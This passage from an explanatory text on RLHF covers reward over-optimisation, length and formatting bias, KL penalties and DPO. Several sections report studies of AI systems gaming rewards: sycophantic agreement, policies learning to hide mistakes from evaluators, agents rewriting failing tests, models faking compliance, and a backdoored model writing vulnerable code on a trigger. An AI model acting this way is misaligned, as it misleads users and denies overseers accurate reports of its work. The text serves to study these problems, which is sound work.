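The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 4 nats, 1 point above its starting value, and fall back to that value by 16 nats. The PPO curve falls more gently after its peak because log d grows more slowly than d. The PPO formula cannot be right very close to the start, where the curve's slope would be infinite.

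Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

The researchers attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Random noise in the proxy scores cannot explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score, so noise of this kind slows the rise but never turns it into a fall.

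### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. The coefficient b shrank roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew, while a stayed about the same for PPO. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave much better results, while making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

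Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size mattered less than they expected. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than those trained without one, but the same gold score. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their PPO settings, and they ran all their other PPO experiments without a penalty.

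They found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in which the best achievable gain grows as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They derive it for a simplified model in which response quality is normally distributed, then test it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

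For the smallest proxy, the formula with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A formula with log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to choose between them. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies. Formulas with M or √M fitted much worse in every test.

Collecting more comparisons therefore helps only a little. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. In the theory, the KL divergence a developer should allow grows with log M, so doubling the comparisons justifies about 0.7 more nats. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so whether the law holds for PPO is an open question.

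Humans did not judge the results in either set of experiments. A gold reward model also has errors, and a proxy trained on its labels can learn them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves do not measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Length, the best documented error

Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit made a summary longer, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, as often as people preferred it. When the edit made a summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures), while people preferred it 76% of the time.

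Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's improvement came from this bias. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three sets of preferences, WebGPT (human judgements of answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (dialogue in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse response). They grouped responses of similar length and measured how much the score rose within each group. The rest of the total gain came from writing longer responses.

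They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close a response came to a target length. The win rates in the table are against the SFT model, as judged by OpenAI models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
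| Win rate with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The learned reward models were therefore no more useful than a target length. But the judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to add useful description to reach the target. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, though on Stack it hardly changed.

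The bias towards length was much weaker in the data than in the reward models. In WebGPT, people preferred the longer response 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. During training, the model's predictions remained uncertain for most comparisons. The comparisons it learned easily were mostly ones the longer response had won, and it then favoured the longer response with high confidence even in pairs where the shorter one was better.

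Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often worked on only one of the three datasets. On Stack, the new policy wrote shorter responses than the SFT model and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped the score from improving on two of the datasets.

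Formatting has a similar effect in newer models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy until its average response had about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. Deleting the headers and bold text lowered the reward-model score by 0.17 standard deviations, deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.03, and deleting all of them lowered it by 0.49. Each kind of formatting partly made up for the loss of the other, so removing one kind at a time would underestimate the bias.

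However, longer responses are not always a sign of exploitation. When the researchers switched to better reward models, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons instead of 3,000, the policy's responses became longer and more heavily formatted, but their scores from two stronger reward models also rose.

### When the KL penalty gives no protection

The KL penalty relies on the policy having to move far from the reference model to reach extreme scores. In the normally distributed case that Aouad and colleagues analyse, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference model can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved that this protection can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more likely than under a normal distribution.

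Suppose the reward model's errors alone give a response from the reference model a score above t with probability 1/t³. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy could give one of those responses 1% of the time and otherwise behave exactly like the reference model. Its KL divergence from the reference model would be at most 0.01 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.21 nats, but its average score would rise by about 10 or more.

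The policy can do even better with responses that score above a million, which the reference model produces once in 10^18 responses. Producing one of these every 10,000 responses raises the policy's average score by about 100 or more, with a KL divergence of at most 0.004 nats. The average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero, so no value of β prevents this exploitation. The policy's true quality stays about the same as the reference model's, even though its average score is much higher, because nearly all its responses are unchanged.

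This can happen only if scores keep growing faster than the logarithm of their rarity, without limit. A language model with a maximum response length cannot strictly meet this condition, because it has a finite number of possible responses and one of them has the highest score. Capping the reward also rules it out. Scores could still behave this way over a limited range, though, and developers can check by scoring a large sample from the reference model. In a million responses, the highest score would be about 5 standard deviations above the mean if scores were normally distributed, and more than 100 under the 1/t³ rule.

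The policy also has to find the extreme responses. A run the size of InstructGPT's, with 256,000 sampled responses, would be unlikely to produce a one-in-a-billion response by chance. It could reach one only through a series of less extreme responses, each scoring higher than the last.

### Stopping early or raising the penalty

Early stopping preserves the gain made before the peak, and the experiments with human and gold judges both found such a gain. The peak is hard to find without a gold model because it does not show in the training score. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so a run with a small policy, which needs less compute, might show where to stop a larger one. Both runs would have to use the same reward model and the same algorithm, because PPO and best-of-n peak at very different KL divergences.

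A stronger KL penalty gives less control than the exact solution implies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed a reward model to favour formatting and continued training with different values of β. At first the policy moved equally fast at every value. Raising β from 0.0025 to 0.01 cut the eventual increase in formatting by about half, whereas the exact solution would have cut it by three-quarters. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, tripling the penalty shortened WebGPT responses from 230 to 120 tokens, but judges preferred the shorter responses to the standard policy's only 45% of the time.

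### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. Developers can use the lowest of the models' scores as the reward, or subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the scores diverge. The scores should be close together for responses similar to the training data and further apart for unfamiliar ones, so either method mostly lowers the least reliable scores.

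In the example with three responses, suppose three reward models give the same scores to A and B but score C at 1.5, 0.3 and −0.5. If the reward for each response is the lowest of its three scores, the best policy at β = 0.1 chooses A more than 99% of the time. But if all three models overrate C, with scores of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4, the best policy chooses C 65% of the time, and true quality falls to −0.29.

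Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors such as a bias towards length. This fits the ensemble studies that Aouad and colleagues cite. Coste and colleagues (2024) reported that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

New comparisons give the reward model information about the responses the policy now produces. In the example, labellers comparing responses from the policy trained at β = 0.1 would nearly always be choosing between A and C. They would choose A, and the next reward model would learn to give C a low score. In the early experiments by Christiano, Ziegler and their colleagues, collecting new comparisons during training prevented some failures that had occurred with a fixed set.

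Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model for each round. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, four rounds would add 3.5 points to the 4.2 from a single round. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. It also implies that extra rounds do not reduce the noise in the scores.

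Each round corrects only the errors that the policy has already exploited, and the next policy may exploit others. A 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues, cited by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, found that over-optimisation persists when developers repeat the stages. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that the policy and the reward model can also develop the same blind spots, which further rounds would not correct.

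### Hedging against unknown errors

Another approach is to choose a policy that does reasonably well under any reward function close to the learned one. Standard robust optimisation maximises the reward in the worst of these cases. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is too cautious. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward function.

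The method allows for a fixed total error in the scores for each prompt. For a given policy, the worst case puts all of this error on one response that has a high score but a low probability. In practice, the method adds a bonus to the reward during GRPO training so that the policy does not make such responses too unlikely.

In tests with a separate gold reward model, the highest gold score during training was 1.43 with the new method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with standard robust optimisation. Standard robust optimisation's result shows that too much caution can lower the gold score more than over-optimisation does.

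Hedging does not identify which score is wrong. For responses A, B and C, with a total error of 1, the exact solution gives C a probability of 75% and A 25%. Maximising the score alone would always choose C, so hedging does better, but most of the responses would still be wrong.

### Forecasting what an edit will do

Developers often respond to exploitation by editing the reward model, for example by adding a length penalty, but they usually find out what the edit does only after another training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to forecast the edit's effect without training. Developers sample about 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. They then calculate the covariance, among responses to the same prompt, between a feature such as length and the change in score.

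Suppose four responses to a prompt have 0, 4, 8 and 12 bold phrases, and an edit changes their scores by 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The covariance between the number of bold phrases and the change in score is −0.5, so the forecast is that training will reduce bold text. The same score changes give a forecast for any feature a program can measure, so no one has to know in advance which features the edit affects.

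To test this, the researchers made eight edited reward models that changed the reward for headers, lists and other features, plus an unedited control. They recorded every forecast before training began, then trained six policies against each model. They left two edits out of the analysis because many responses grew to the maximum length. Across the other six edits, the forecast had the same direction for all six policies in 20 cases, and it was right in all 20. It also explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 training steps. When they replaced the reward model with one of the better-trained versions, the forecast was right in all seven such cases and explained 66%.

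Exploitation was harder to predict. The researchers measured it as the gap between the training reward model's score and that of the two stronger models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap (correlation 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the ranking had largely reversed (correlation −0.77), so a 30-step trial run would have been just as misleading. The policies changed most after edits that reduced the reward for headers, eventually by two to three times as much as forecast. For the three better-trained reward models, the order stayed the same.

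All these results come from one small policy, and reward models were used in place of human judges. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking the KL divergence after an edit and repeating the forecast at a later checkpoint, because the policy's incentives change as its responses do. In one test, cutting the reward for formatting created an incentive that had changed sign by step 400.

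## Failures that an accurate reward model does not prevent

A reward model that always predicted labellers' choices correctly would leave the policy no errors to exploit, but training could still go wrong. Labellers sometimes prefer a wrong answer, and an accurate reward model passes that preference on to the policy. Training can also change properties of the policy that the labellers' comparisons did not test, such as its ability to translate or its confidence in its answers.

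### Labellers reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more favourably on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

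Those assistants are long out of date, but the study also looked for the cause in the training data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression using only these features correctly predicted labellers' choices in 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of labellers' choices, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

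No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but policy optimisation can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and the reward model learns this exactly. It then scores agreement higher by log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. If the reference model agrees with mistaken users 10% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 agrees with them 55% of the time. A reward of 0.24 for truthfulness would keep the rate at 10%, so the rate rises only if the preference for agreement is stronger than the preference for truthfulness.

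Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model. This made the responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to give biased feedback. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages had probably contributed.

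The same reward model selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers placed a request for truthful responses before the dialogue it scored.

More human labels would not necessarily solve the problem. For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues compared responses that corrected it with a persuasive response that agreed with it. The reward model scored the persuasive response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive response, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive response still scored higher 45% of the time.

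Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. When they chose wrongly, it was probably because they could not tell which response was true, rather than because they enjoyed flattery.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers measure sycophancy in five ways and do not test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. A model that changes its answer after an objection might reasonably be treating the objection as evidence. The criticism is weaker when the model abandons a correct answer and the user has given no reason, because the user ends up with a worse answer whether or not the behaviour counts as sycophancy.

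### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

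OpenAI gave a longer explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

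Combining reward signals can favour flattery over honesty even if every signal accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0 and 1. If the ratings signal has 20% of the weight, the honest response scores higher overall, at 0.80 to 0.52. If it has 40%, the flattering response scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.60.

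OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt as a temporary fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials went well. It also planned to add an optional test phase for volunteers, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and offer users more ways to adjust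 the model's personality.

The case is good evidence that approval can mislead even a developer with many other checks. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no measurements of sycophancy before and after each change. The feedback also came from users judging their own conversations. Labellers may be harder to flatter because they have written instructions and no personal stake in the response.

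### Which stage teaches a model to give way

The GPT-4o case and Sharma and colleagues' data both suggest that human preferences are one cause of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also reviews evidence that some kinds of sycophancy increase after training on preferences. But other researchers have found sycophancy in base models, which have not yet been trained on human feedback.

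Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The models came from five families, each with a base model and at least one later version. The researchers measured the lead, in log-probability, of the model's own answer over another option, and how much of that lead disappeared when the prompt claimed that the other option was right.

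Whether a claim changes a model's answer depends on both the answer's initial lead and how much the claim reduces it. Suppose a base model's lead is 1 and a claim reduces it by 1.5, so the answer changes. After training, the lead is 4 and the same claim reduces it by 2, so the model keeps its answer even though the claim influenced it more.

Measured this way, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model family and dataset, and the trained model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect had nothing to do with trust, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor saying it was right.

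The results were different when the researchers tested whether models give way in conversation. They let the model answer, then objected without giving a reason or an alternative answer. Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, at every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they were unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of.

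Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, where B was wrong, the trained models switched to B on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence followed their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. Most of them gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones, which suggests they were complying rather than weighing evidence.

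A biased reward model cannot be the only cause of this behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way most often after supervised fine-tuning alone, and preference training then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every training stage. Developers therefore need to check their demonstrations as well as their comparisons. The experiments used two-turn conversations and single-letter answers, so they do not show how models that reason before answering would behave.

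### Wrong answers that evaluators approve

Sycophancy depends on knowing or guessing what the user believes. A policy can also win approval for a wrong answer by making its mistakes harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches a policy to do this, using tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

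In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another model wrote a program, and ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

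Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected on a public website. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This was meant to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

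Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training to 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each answer. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose. The table shows how the judgements changed. The last column covers questions that both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
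|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the programming task, the evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the earlier model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. One passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

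In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report serious problems with the reading experiment. The training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received no passage. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could only reward convincing arguments.

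The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full text accounted for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

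Wen's team replied in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies cut long prompts to save computation. The team had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text.

The reply justifies using a poorly informed judge, but not a policy that also could not find the answer. The reading results therefore show what can happen when the policy cannot find the correct answer, rather than what standard training usually does. The programming results are more convincing, because the program shortened only about a third of the problems. However, the 384-token limit on solutions may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

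### When tasks outgrow the judge

Both studies bear on a broader worry, that approval will become a worse guide as models take on tasks that people cannot check. To see why, suppose a judge approves every correct answer and catches a share c of the wrong ones. If a share q of the policy's answers are correct, the approval rate is 1 − c(1 − q). The table compares an easy task with a hard one.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
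|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (q) | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong answers caught (c) | 90% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 82% | 72% |
| Approval if q rises by 10 points | 91% | 76% |
| Approval if c falls by 10 points | 84% | 79% |

The policy gains more by being right more often on the easy task, but more by hiding its mistakes on the hard one. Hiding mistakes gains more when the share of mistakes the judge catches is smaller than the share of answers that are wrong. An accurate reward model does not prevent this, because it reproduces the judge's approval.

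The calculation leaves out how hard each improvement is to learn, which can matter more. When Fluri and colleagues gave the policy the full passages, it improved by answering correctly. Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence that difficulty makes judgements less reliable, since both their crowd workers and their reward model did worse on harder misconceptions. Their persuasive responses were chosen from 4,096 attempts by a model told to be sycophantic, so the test shows how people can fail but doesn't measure how often ordinary training makes them fail.

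One response is to give judges more help. A second model could point out errors in an answer, write test cases or break a task into parts that a person can check. Two models could also argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them, a method called debate. Wen and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. But they point out that few such methods have been tested on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters most here. A critic model trained on people's approval could also learn to write convincing but wrong criticisms.

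Another response is to replace the judge with an automatic check wherever an answer can be verified. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policy got more answers right and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. This supports using such checks, provided that they cover what matters. Their programming reward was also an automatic check, but its two simple tests were not enough to make the programs correct.

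Similarly, Wang, Tian and colleagues note that checking the final answer to a mathematics problem can reward a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Many requests have no answer to check. The GPT-4o update did some of its harm in conversations about people's feelings and decisions, where a developer still has to decide what a good response is.

### Abilities lost during training

Even with perfect judges, training on comparisons from one set of prompts can make the model worse at other tasks. In early InstructGPT models, PPO lowered performance on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible ending to a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning that the model loses some ability elsewhere when it is trained to follow people's wishes.

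This could happen even if the reward model made no mistakes. An update that improved responses to customers' mostly English prompts could also change parameters the language model used for translating French, and the loss would not show up in any comparison.

The remedy, mixing pre-training text into the updates, adds a second term to the objective:

average net reward + γ × average of log π(pre-training text)

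The coefficient γ sets the weight of the second term. If a change to the parameters improves a customer's story but makes the model worse at predicting French, the first term rises and the second falls, so training favours changes that improve one without harming the other. Ouyang and colleagues named this method PPO-ptx and report that it greatly reduced the performance losses without lowering labellers' preference for the model.

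The KL penalty protects the policy's abilities less directly than training on pre-training text does. It measures changes only in the policy's responses to the training prompts, so the policy could stay close to the reference model on those and still get worse at tasks those prompts don't cover. Pre-training text covers a much wider range of language, but training on it takes extra computation and may still not preserve abilities that are rare in ordinary text.

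The loss varies between models and tests. In the open models that Yao and colleagues measured, the later stages changed accuracy by a few percentage points on three of the four question sets, and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. Particular skills can change more than these averages, so developers need the regression tests described earlier.

### Less variety and more confidence

Kirk and colleagues found that policy optimisation also makes responses more alike. Part of the reason is that the reward model scores each response separately. The tenth copy of a good poem gets the same score as the first, and only the KL penalty counteracts the loss of variety.

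Suppose three opening lines for a story are equally likely under the reference model, and an accurate reward model scores them 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. These differences are so small that labellers would choose the first line over the second only 51% of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the policy that maximises the training objective gives the first line 92% of the time, the second 7.5% and the third less than 1%. Real runs stop short of this solution, but they move towards it. The loss of variety matters most for requests such as brainstorming, which made up 11% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, because a user who asks again wants something new.

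The same concentration of probability affects calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, 70% of them are right. Next-token training encourages calibration because if a model's best guess between two answers is right 70% of the time, its average loss is lowest when it gives that guess a probability of 70%.

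Even a perfectly accurate reward for correct answers can leave a model's probabilities no longer showing how reliable its answers are. Consider a question with two possible answers, where the model's best guess is right 70% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, always giving the best guess earns 0.70 on average, while giving it 70% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time earns only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the best policy gives the guess a probability of 99%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

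Yao and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Post-training increased the lead of the model's preferred answer over the next one by a factor of about two to twenty. On general-knowledge questions, the released models typically gave their own answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. Yao and colleagues did not measure calibration directly, but they cite earlier reports that base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than the assistants made from them. Supervised fine-tuning had already increased the lead in the model families where they could test it, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

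Greater confidence makes a model less likely to abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a user's bad suggestion, but also less likely to change a wrong answer when corrected. A test that counts only how often a model changes its answer would score both effects as improvements.

### Behaviour outside the training prompts

Developers train on a limited range of prompts and hope the resulting behaviour carries over to others. Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that it does. InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such requests were very rare in its training data. GPT-3 needed more careful prompting for the same tasks.

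A model that follows instructions in a new setting may not keep its other good behaviours there. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the same wrong suggestion had a much larger effect when it came after the model's answer than when it came before the question. A developer who tested suggestions only before the question could conclude that the model resists them, then find that it accepts them later in a conversation. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, while people were increasingly asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

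The difference is greater when a model acts as an agent, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal. In chat training, labellers compare responses, usually one message at a time. An agent can also edit files, run programs and change the tests that determine its reward. If labellers have only compared messages, the reward model has no examples of which actions are acceptable. A policy might refuse to help a user cheat, yet rewrite a failing test when working on code, because nothing in its training connected the two.

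Wang, Tian and colleagues review evidence that reward exploitation can spread to new settings. In some experiments, models that had learned harmless-looking shortcuts went on to conceal their intentions or pretend to comply with training, and some of this behaviour survived later safety training. The reviewers attribute this to the model learning a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. If so, training on chat prompts might correct the behaviour that evaluators test without removing the strategy.

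Researchers disagree about how far these experiments apply to ordinary training. Wen and colleagues point out that several well-known studies produced bad behaviour deliberately. In one 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write vulnerable code whenever a particular trigger appeared, and the behaviour persisted through safety training. This shows that safety training can fail to remove behaviour that its prompts never trigger, but not that such behaviour develops without someone deliberately training it.

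Methods for detecting bad behaviour may not carry over either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal states. It had identified vulnerable code from the deliberately trained model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on incorrect programs from their own model, which nobody had trained to mislead.

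## Dropping, merging or replacing a stage

Few developers now run the three stages exactly as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Developers can merge reward modelling with policy optimisation, use a model in place of human labellers, replace the reward model with an automatic check, or start reinforcement learning from the base model without supervised fine-tuning. Each change saves effort but has a drawback, so the choice depends on the task, the data and the computing power available.

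### Merging stages two and three

PPO needs a reward model, a value model and a steady supply of new responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only the comparisons, the policy and the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the exact solution of the stage-three objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

This formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy would be the best one:

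r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can calculate this reward directly, because Z is still a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B)/π_ref(B))

In the earlier example, the reference model gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each, A scored one point more than B, and the best policy at β = 0.5 gave A a probability of 0.88. We can recover the one-point difference from these probabilities, since 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 1.0.

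The final step is to put this gap into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown best policy. If a labeller preferred A to B, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

A program can compute all four probabilities by running the two models over the stored responses. Training then works much like supervised fine-tuning, and the policy never has to generate new responses.

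Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the implicit reward, because the policy also serves as the reward model. They prove that this form can represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, DPO selects the one for which Z equals 1.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the update is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. In experiments without this weighting, the model could degenerate. Cai (2025) points out in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that, apart from this weighting, the update is the same as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one.

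By the earlier estimate for 7-billion-parameter models, DPO's policy and reference model take 126 gigabytes of memory, half the 252 that PPO's four models take. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times that of DPO-style methods.

### What a fixed set of pairs leaves open

In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy, but DPO learns from a finite set of stored pairs, and its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in each pair have changed relative to each other.

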